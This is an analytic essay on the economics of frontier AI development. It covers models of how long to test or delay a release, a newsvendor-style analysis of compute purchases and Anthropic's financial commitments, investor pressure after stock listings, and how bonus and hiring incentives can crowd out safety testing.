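If outsiders bear most of the harm, a test that is worth 40 to everyone together is worth only 8 to the company, so the company can act rationally and still test too little. If the chance of danger is 50%, the test loses its value because even a model that passes has a one-in-six chance of being unsafe, which is too high for the release to be worth anything on average. The company would then need a better test or a safer model.

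If a company forecasts that its next model will be twice as useful and twice as dangerous, the value of releasing it immediately doubles, and so does the value of testing it first. Suppose each month of delay used to lose 5 units of benefit and now loses 10. If the company could justify up to eight months of testing before, it can still justify eight, because the value of testing has doubled too. The forecast favours delay only if harm grows faster than benefit, or if the extra time becomes more productive.

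Rapid progress can also make safeguards less effective. If a test designed for weaker systems now catches only 40% of unsafe models, its value falls to 20. Having time to raise the detection rate back to 80% is worth another 20. Amodei warns of this kind of lag when he says that AI-driven progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. A critic of delay can reply that the models may have changed again by the time the new test is ready. This is a good objection to delaying a release while training continues at full speed, but a much weaker one to slowing the training itself.

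### How much protection extra time buys

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) shows how much depends on this number. Gan models one laboratory that, at full speed, would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way, a judgement taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

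Suppose a regulator wants to keep the danger to about 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the danger would halve every 2.9 months if the laboratory put all its compute into safety, so reaching the limit would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, reaching the limit would take 34 months, and no plan could satisfy both conditions.

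Delay has a smaller downside in this model than it first appears, because the laboratory's compute keeps growing while it waits. After a year on safety research, it would have four times as much. It could then follow its original development schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

Slowing down can also add danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger from using a model, which builds up each month, from the danger from training a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. A slower company spends more months exposed to the first danger, and it reduces the second only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. The same scenario implies that slowing full-speed development by a month removes about 6% of the total danger. But slower development would make catastrophe more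 likely if all the danger came from having models in use and weak models were as dangerous as strong ones.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a whole economy should switch to a new technology that may later prove harmful. They assume a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, occurring after 20 years on average. The damage would be one to five times the output of each industry that uses the technology, and half of those industries could not switch back.

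People in this model learn about the risk by waiting. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one will ever happen falls from 20% to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where harm would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

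A better technology is a reason for more patience here because the damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes distant benefits count for more, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This holds only when the damage is larger than the technology's output. When it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about how people learn of a technology's harms. They assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate however few people use the technology, while Gans assumes that it arrives only through use. Each assumption can be right for some dangers. A company can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but it may have to release the model to find out how millions of people come to depend on it.

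The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to AI companies' decisions. They are based on modest growth rates, and the mathematics works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%. Forecasts inside AI companies imply much faster change. The more useful finding is that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, as in the release example.

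### How much risk the benefits justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published in a journal the following year, the economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against human extinction. He first supposes that AI raises living standards by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year, and that ratio rises as people get richer. Society should keep using AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

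How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would reach 33%. If the value of extra income falls faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Both results assume that using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not use AI at all, even if every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being.

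Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth to 10% a year. If extra income keeps much of its value, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. Under the more cautious assumption that extra income loses value faster, the limit is 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because people can enjoy only so much. But AI could also prevent deaths from causes such as cancer, which Jones (2025) sets against deaths from AI in a set of slides. If AI halves the death rate, the limit under the cautious assumption rises to 29%, because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra possessions do.

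A company that expects AI to cure diseases therefore has a much better argument for taking risks than one that expects it mainly to make people richer. But Jones's gamble is a choice between using AI and not using it. He acknowledges that safety work might reduce the risk and that waiting for it could be the best policy. The prospect of cures could justify a 29% risk only if waiting could not reduce it.

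### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom adds the option of waiting. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded and cured ageing. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence and never building it, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

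A company can also launch later, after safety work has reduced the risk. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
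| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and a long wait is unnecessary if it succeeds quickly. The longest delays come in between.

These results depend heavily on how many people die during the wait. In Bostrom's basic model, a company should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom takes people to have 40 years left to live, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year before launch. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the company should launch when the risk reaches about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, that means waiting eight months.

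But the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.75% of the population a year. At that rate, the company should wait about 11 years, until the risk falls to 6%. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still many times longer than eight months.

Values can also reverse the answer. If the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, then in the basic model, launching at once is best. If people also discount future years of life by 3% a year, it is best never to launch. If, in addition, life after a successful launch would be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

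In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and critics have attacked the paper for omitting everyone who might live later. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in an online discussion of the paper that he does not, all things considered, endorse counting only people already alive, and sees this as one part of a more complete ethical view. Including future generations would make extinction much worse and usually favour a longer wait. Jones also finds that giving the future more weight favours caution when AI brings no health benefits, but if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the risk he would accept from about 30% to 91%.

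In a later version of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom assumes they could remove about 30% of the risk in the first four months and about half within 16 months, before progress slows. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is between 4 and 16 months in seven of his eight scenarios. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns against pausing too early, since people may decide the pause achieved nothing and refuse to pause again when it would help.

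Testing during the pause can lengthen or shorten it. In one scenario, tests raise the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because a system that keeps passing can launch sooner, but the average risk at launch rises slightly.

Bostrom's advice assumes that a company can tell when it has reached the point where it should slow down. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a lot from studying current models, which would put the industry near that point, but a company that expects much more informative models next year could reasonably carry on. AI R&D automation makes the timing harder to judge, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The danger may therefore grow during a pause before release, while researchers are still studying it.

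## Turning a forecast into a compute purchase

Before ordering a data centre, a company's managers predict what future models will be able to do and estimate how much customers will pay for them. They then reserve capacity a year or two ahead and raise the money. The company can revise its forecast at any time, but by the time it has to earn enough to pay the bill, it is too late to order a different amount. It may have to keep paying for years after the forecast has failed.

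### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei explained the calculation to Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales rate extended over a full year) was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed it would have to pay for five years, for a total commitment of $5 trillion.

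If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $50 billion after one year and $250 billion after two, leaving the company $750 billion short in the first year of the contract. If revenue stayed flat for a year and then grew tenfold, it would be only $100 billion when payments began. Amodei thought a company that had bought this much compute would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue.

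He therefore bought enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, not trillions. He said this would cover very good results, though not the full tenfold growth.

Amodei still expected transformative models within a year or two, but he doubted that customers would pay for their abilities so soon. An AI system might invent a cure for a disease, but companies would still have to test the drug, get it approved and manufacture it. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach most people, and polio survives in remote places even though a vaccine has existed for decades.

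To see how much this second delay matters, suppose a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that such models will exist by the end of 2027 and, if they do, a 40% chance that customers will already be spending $1 trillion a year on them. The chance of both is 32%, so the manager can be confident about the technology and still expect that capacity bought for that level of demand would probably sit idle.

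### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Economists have a standard rule for this kind of purchase, the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper costs *c* and sells for *p*, and an unsold paper is worthless, so an extra paper earns *p* − *c* if somebody buys it and loses *c* if nobody does.

Let *F* be the chance that demand turns out to be lower than the order. The expected gain from one more paper is (1 − *F*)(*p* − *c*) − *Fc*, which simplifies to *p* − *c* − *Fp*. The seller should keep adding papers until this reaches zero:

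*F* = (*p* − *c*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the profit margin. At a 50% margin, the seller should order an amount that demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A higher margin justifies a larger order, because a missed sale costs more relative to an unsold paper.

Suppose an AI company starts with $10 billion of revenue and considers five growth rates equally likely over the next two years. Each dollar of compute can serve two dollars of sales, so the margin is 50%. The table shows the company's profit or loss, in billions of dollars, in the first year of the contract.

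| Compute ordered per year | Growth 2× a year (demand 40) | 3× (demand 90) | 5× (demand 250) | 7× (demand 490) | 10× (demand 1,000) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −5 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 90 | −50 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 44 |
| 125 | −85 | −35 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 51 |
| 245 | −205 | −155 | 5 | 245 | 245 | 27 |
| 500 | −460 | −410 | −250 | −10 | 500 | −126 |

The best order on average is $125 billion, enough to serve the middle case of fivefold growth. An order large enough for tenfold growth loses money in four cases out of five.

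The rule also assumes that the buyer survives a bad year. With $50 billion in reserve, this company would go bankrupt if it ordered $125 billion of compute and revenue only doubled each year. The most it can order without that risk is $90 billion. The smaller order lowers average profit by $7 billion but removes a 20% chance of bankruptcy, so it is the better choice if the company's survival is worth more than $35 billion.

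Amodei described Anthropic's policy in similar terms in a December 2025 interview, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. He said the company wanted to buy only what it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, meaning one with a 90% chance of a better result. In the table, this policy would also limit the order to $90 billion, but the limit depends on the reserve. With $122 billion in reserve, the company could order $125 billion and still survive a year of the worst case. Raising money therefore lets a cautious buyer order more without becoming more optimistic, although a contract lasting several years would require a larger reserve.

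The basic rule gives idle chips no value, but Patel objected that an AI company can use them for research. If each idle unit is worth *s* in research, the rule becomes *F* = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *s*). When *s* is half the cost, *F* rises from 50% to 67%, and the best order in the table almost doubles to $245 billion. Patel also thought a real "country of geniuses" would be worth $5 trillion of compute, since it could start its own companies and improve AI even if existing businesses were slow to hire it.

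Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. A company that raised the share of its compute used for training from 50% to 70% would have only 1.4 times as much for training, and the next model would be slightly better. Patel answered that the extra compute would matter if a competitor had it, and Amodei said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Both points can hold, because extra research may be extremely valuable to a company and still bring in no cash by the time the company has to pay for its compute.

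### Lead times and the supply of chips

The further ahead a company has to order, the more its growth forecast matters. Epoch AI estimated lead times for different sizes of investment. The last column of the table below compares a company's revenue at the end of the wait under tenfold and fivefold annual growth.

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time | Tenfold growth compared with fivefold |
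|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | About the same |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year | 1.4 times |
| A data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2–4 times |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | 4–8 times |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years | 4 times |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | 16–32 times |

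Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to a project. Some builders are much faster. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

Epoch expected investors to buy compute in stages, checking the returns before each new order. It calculated that longer lead times could delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. That forecast started from OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI has since planned to triple its spending in 2026, so the slowdown hasn't yet appeared there.

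Frontier companies have been able to grow quickly partly because most of the world's AI chips were used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. These estimates are tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which divide their chips among many uses.

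If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Compute would then have to be planned as far ahead as new chip factories, so a company would need a reliable revenue forecast four or five years ahead, which nobody in the industry has shown they can make.

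### How the companies' strategies differ

The largest technology companies can afford to buy more aggressively than Anthropic. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2025. Under the newsvendor model, they might be right about their own companies, because they have other uses for the chips if demand for frontier models disappoints. Epoch reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and around half of Meta's supported recommendation systems in mid-2025.

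OpenAI has fewer alternatives but has also made large plans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*, OpenAI announced partnerships covering more than 30 gigawatts in 2025, compared with reported plans for at least 10 gigawatts at Anthropic. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, running all of this capacity would cost OpenAI $300 billion to $450 billion a year and Anthropic $100 billion to $150 billion. However, much about OpenAI's deals is unclear, and an announced partnership may not oblige it to buy anything.

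| Company | Spending | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 | Profits from existing businesses |
| Alphabet | Up to $185 billion in 2026 | Profits from existing businesses |
| Meta | Up to $135 billion in 2026 | Profits from existing businesses |
| OpenAI | $50 billion on compute in 2026 | Sales of AI and money from investors |
| Anthropic | $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026, mostly for compute | Sales of AI and money from investors |

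Ma reported the three technology companies' plans in February. These companies buy their buildings and machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even these three are nearing a limit, since capital spending now takes up most of the biggest cloud providers' operating profit. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

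Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "YOLOing", or betting everything because "you only live once", and said some seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". The remark is self-serving, and he gave no evidence about any particular company's planning. A company with other uses for its chips, or with investors willing to cover a bad year, can do the same arithmetic and reasonably order more computing power.

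### How the bets had turned out by late 2026

Anthropic ordered too little compute to meet demand in spring 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the company's efforts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, its programming tool, perform worse at least three times, once for more than a month. The article also suggests that OpenAI's earlier deals, which had looked reckless to some, might now be an advantage. The shortage was partly a result of Amodei's own choice, since he had said in February that Anthropic's compute would not cover full tenfold growth.

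Anthropic filled part of the gap by renting compute from a competitor. xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, had more capacity at Colossus than it could use. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. Epoch thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. Forlini reported that by October, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX gave it access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

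The shortage also made Anthropic look unusually profitable. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar and made its first operating profit. Strong demand was the main reason, but with more compute Anthropic would probably have served more customers, run more research and reported a lower margin.

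Growth then slowed. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Revenue more than doubled between the first two quarters but rose only 45% in the third. Williams thinks demand for products such as Claude Code may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown more to stronger competition and a run of weak Anthropic models, and expects growth to recover.

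Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Another 45% rise would take the annual rate to about $97 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the $100 billion that tenfold growth implied for the end of 2026. Four more quarters at the same pace would take it to about $430 billion at the end of 2027. On this trend, Anthropic probably lost sales in 2026 because of Amodei's caution, but an order for $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 would have been ruinous.

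OpenAI's bet looks riskier, though it has not failed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI's plans depend on fast growth. If it has 12 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2027, as Epoch supposes for illustration, Amodei's cost figures imply that it would pay $120 billion to $180 billion a year, about 9 to 14 times its 2025 revenue.

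### Paying for the compute

Anthropic has also become a much larger buyer since the spring. In November it amended its prospectus to report $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The new commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030, well below the $1 trillion a year that Amodei refused to spend.

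The company cannot simply cancel most of this if demand falls. Tully counted $630 billion in seven earlier agreements, 70% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic has some freedom to change its mind about the remaining 30%, or about $190 billion. It is giving up flexibility elsewhere by buying chips for data centres that other companies run, since chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. For this programme, called Anthropic Direct, Forlini reports five-year leases worth $125.2 billion before interest.

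Some of the money comes from suppliers. Potential financing includes $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own stakes in Anthropic, rent compute to it, buy its models and compete with it. These arrangements make a large purchase easier to finance, but they concentrate risk. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, a supplier could lose a customer and much of the value of its investment at the same time.

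Shareholders supplied much of the rest. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

These figures allow a test of Amodei's claim that Anthropic would survive a bad outcome. If revenue never rose above its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $286 billion by the end of 2030, $166 billion less than the obligations due by then. The June reserves and the money from the listing total about $203 billion, which would cover that gap and leave $37 billion for more than four years of salaries and all other expenses. Anthropic might survive that with deep cuts. If revenue fell by half, the company would run out of money with more than $100 billion of these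 obligations unpaid. A price war is therefore more dangerous to Anthropic than a plateau in sales, and Herrera and Kahn note that the company warns investors it may have to cut its prices.

### How commitments create pressure to release

Once a company has signed a contract for compute, it has to pay on schedule even if it delays a model and the revenue from it. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, or about $194 million a day. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A forecast first used to justify buying capacity can therefore become a sales target, which managers then need new models to reach.

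However, the pressure is weaker than the size of the bill suggests. For a manager considering a delay, the relevant figure is the revenue the new model would add. Suppose a model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the third-quarter rate, holding it back for a month would cost about $560 million, less than 0.3% of the $203 billion in reserves and new money, so Anthropic can afford a month of extra testing. It would lose much more if customers moved to a competitor's better model during that month and did not come back.

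Weak demand can also speed up development. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. If customers need only $30 billion of compute, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute left for research. If customers need $70 billion of compute, profit rises to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute is left for research.

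A company that has bought too much compute has both the means to train a stronger model quickly and a financial reason to release it. Buying less limits both. Anthropic held back at first, but bought far more after the shortage in spring.

### Investors and stock-market listings

Shareholders could add to the pressure because they have paid for growth that has not happened yet. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and that price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. This valuation is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that a public company has to deliver predictable growth and profit under constant scrutiny. A delay for safety reasons would make both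 harder.

The valuation may already have reflected slower growth. In late October, Tully gave an expected range of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, well above the final figure. The third-quarter slowdown could explain some of the difference, but the wider market was also weak. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes hit seven-month lows on the first day of trading, even as the shares closed 17% above the offer price. It isn't possible to say how much of the difference came from the slower quarter.

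Anthropic encourages investors to expect rapid progress. In its video for prospective shareholders, Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles", but added that the company had to manage the risks and run a viable business. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Once Anthropic had sold shares on this basis, its managers would find it awkward to slow their automation of AI R&D unless rivals slowed theirs too.

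A critical essay, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, argues that Anthropic loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. The sequence is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of a causal link because Anthropic's valuation was rising so steadily that almost any later decision, including a stricter safety rule, would also have come at a higher valuation.

Anthropic's ownership rules are better evidence against direct investor control. According to its prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes. Outside shareholders cannot vote out management for delaying a model. But these rules don't guarantee caution. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders face the same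 compute bills regardless of who owns the shares.

Investors also bought the shares after Amodei had publicly called for slower development and the company had warned them of catastrophic risks. Some may have accepted that safety could reduce their returns, while others may have assumed that Anthropic would slow down only if its competitors did. The sale shows that a company can talk about danger and still raise money, but not how shareholders would react to a long delay.

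Selling shares can reduce the pressure for a time. Before the listing, Anthropic needed investors' approval to raise the money, and a delayed model or a poor quarter could have lowered the share price. Now that it has the cash, it could use some of it to wait.

OpenAI has not yet completed such a sale. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company, then valued at $852 billion, was seeking to raise $60 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, expects it to list in 2027. If OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than its compute bill, a successful new model would be one of the few quick ways to reassure investors. OpenAI therefore probably faces more financial pressure than Anthropic to release models early, at least until it has raised the money.

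## How pay, promotion and resources reward ambition or caution

A company's bills affect its models only through the decisions of its managers and staff, who have their own salaries, shares and careers. Some of their rewards favour speed, even when nobody has decided to neglect safety, and others favour caution. Economists and psychologists have good explanations for most of these effects. The evidence from AI companies is fairly good on share ownership and on one dispute over compute, but poor on bonuses and promotions.

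### Who joins, who leaves and who leads

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations come to resemble their founders because they attract similar people, hire those who fit and lose those who don't. Someone who joined a frontier AI company before it had much to sell probably expected rapid progress, since a sceptic could have chosen a safer job. When these companies succeeded, the early staff had the experience and the shares, and many now run them.

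AI leaders' past success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Suppose that half the people who bet on rapid progress have real insight and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are guessing and are right 50% of the time. A forecast from this group is right 65% of the time. After one correct forecast, the chance that a person has real insight rises from 50% to 62%, but the chance that their next forecast is right rises only from 65% to 68%. AI leaders have been right more than once, but many of their successes followed from a single belief, that more compute would produce better models. Those successes are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

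Departures also change which views remain inside a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who later led the work on *AI 2027*, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. If so, the departures left OpenAI with a larger share of people who made ambitious forecasts without being cautious about them.

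Employees who leave one AI company may join another. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, both joined Anthropic. Moves like these can make one company less cautious and its rival more so.

Anthropic tries to select for caution when it hires. It asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). One candidate wrote online that they had answered honestly that they would not welcome this. The question probably worked better before the press reported it, because coaches can now supply the right answer, and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching to get into the company.

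### Why shipping is easier to reward than testing

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the school can't measure.

Safety testing is hard to measure because success means that no accident happens. If good testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% per launch, a team that tests well has a 90% chance of no accidents over ten launches, and a team that tests badly has an 82% chance. A manager who looks only at accidents usually cannot tell the two teams apart, but can easily see which one launched first.

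Consider an employee who divides a 40-hour week between shipping and testing. Each activity produces output equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the early hours achieve more than the later ones. The company values both outputs equally and would do best with 20 hours of each. But the employee's bonus depends on

*w*√*s* + (1 − *w*)√*t*

where *s* is the hours spent on shipping, *t* is the hours spent on testing and *w* is the weight on shipping. The bonus is largest when another minute of either activity would add the same amount, which happens when *t*/*s* = ((1 − *w*)/*w*)².

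| Weight on shipping in the bonus | Hours of testing | Total output, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 100% |
| 60% | 12.3 | 98% |
| 70% | 6.2 | 93% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 78% |
| 100% | 0 | 71% |

An employee whose bonus gives testing a 20% weight spends only 6% of the week on testing. The employee may care about safety and may never have heard a manager call testing unimportant.

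Paying directly for testing is difficult because a bonus for each flaw found gives testers a reason to report many trivial flaws instead of spending a month on one that might be serious. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be the better contract, provided the employee will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. They also proposed dividing the jobs, so that some people ship and earn bonuses while others test for a fixed salary. This is an economic argument for a separate safety team.

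There is little direct evidence that AI companies pay or promote people in a way that discourages testing. Fortune's sources said OpenAI gave its staff just nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Both accounts are about time and priorities and don't cover how OpenAI sets bonuses or decides promotions.

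Better evidence would include the companies' written bonus criteria, the promotion rates of safety and product staff with similar experience, and the later careers of people who had delayed a launch. Until someone publishes this evidence, Holmström and Milgrom's theory is a good reason to suspect a problem, but it can't show that a particular company has one.

Publishing can make safety work more visible, since a well-known paper gives a researcher something to show a manager or another employer. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about risks. If this was accurate, that influence would have removed one of the few visible rewards for such work.

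### How planning from the inside produces bold forecasts

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of planning a project. People who take the inside view think through the steps of their own project, while those who take the outside view look at how similar projects turned out.

Kahneman once helped a team write a school course on judgement and decision-making. Its members expected to finish in about 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on such courses, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

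Competition for money and staff inside a company makes this worse. Suppose ten teams each propose a project that needs 12 months, and their estimates are right on average but typically miss by about three months in either direction. The shortest of the ten estimates will average about 7.4 months. If the company funds the team that gave it, the project will on average run more than four months late, even though nobody exaggerated. Economists call this the winner's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists it, along with overconfidence, among the biases to expect in a young AI industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the argument rests on what is known about such industries in general.

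The outside view also has a weakness in AI, because it depends on finding comparable cases. Forecasters who reasoned from earlier progress in mathematics underestimated how fast later progress would be, and staff who saw new models early were often more accurate. The inside view probably misleads people more about when a particular project will be finished than about the general direction of progress.

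Overconfidence can also make safety plans too optimistic. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. There was no comparable project on which to base that deadline. A company might correct for overconfidence about its capabilities by buying less compute, as Anthropic did, and still be overconfident about its safeguards.

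### How shares tie staff to growth

Most of the money that senior people can make at these companies comes from shares. Amodei's pay for 2025 was $18 million, mostly in stock, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* noted that this put him in the middle ranks of technology chiefs. His pay was tiny compared with the stake he already owned. Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders each hold about 240 million shares, a stake that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued at about $14 billion before the company's stock-market listing.

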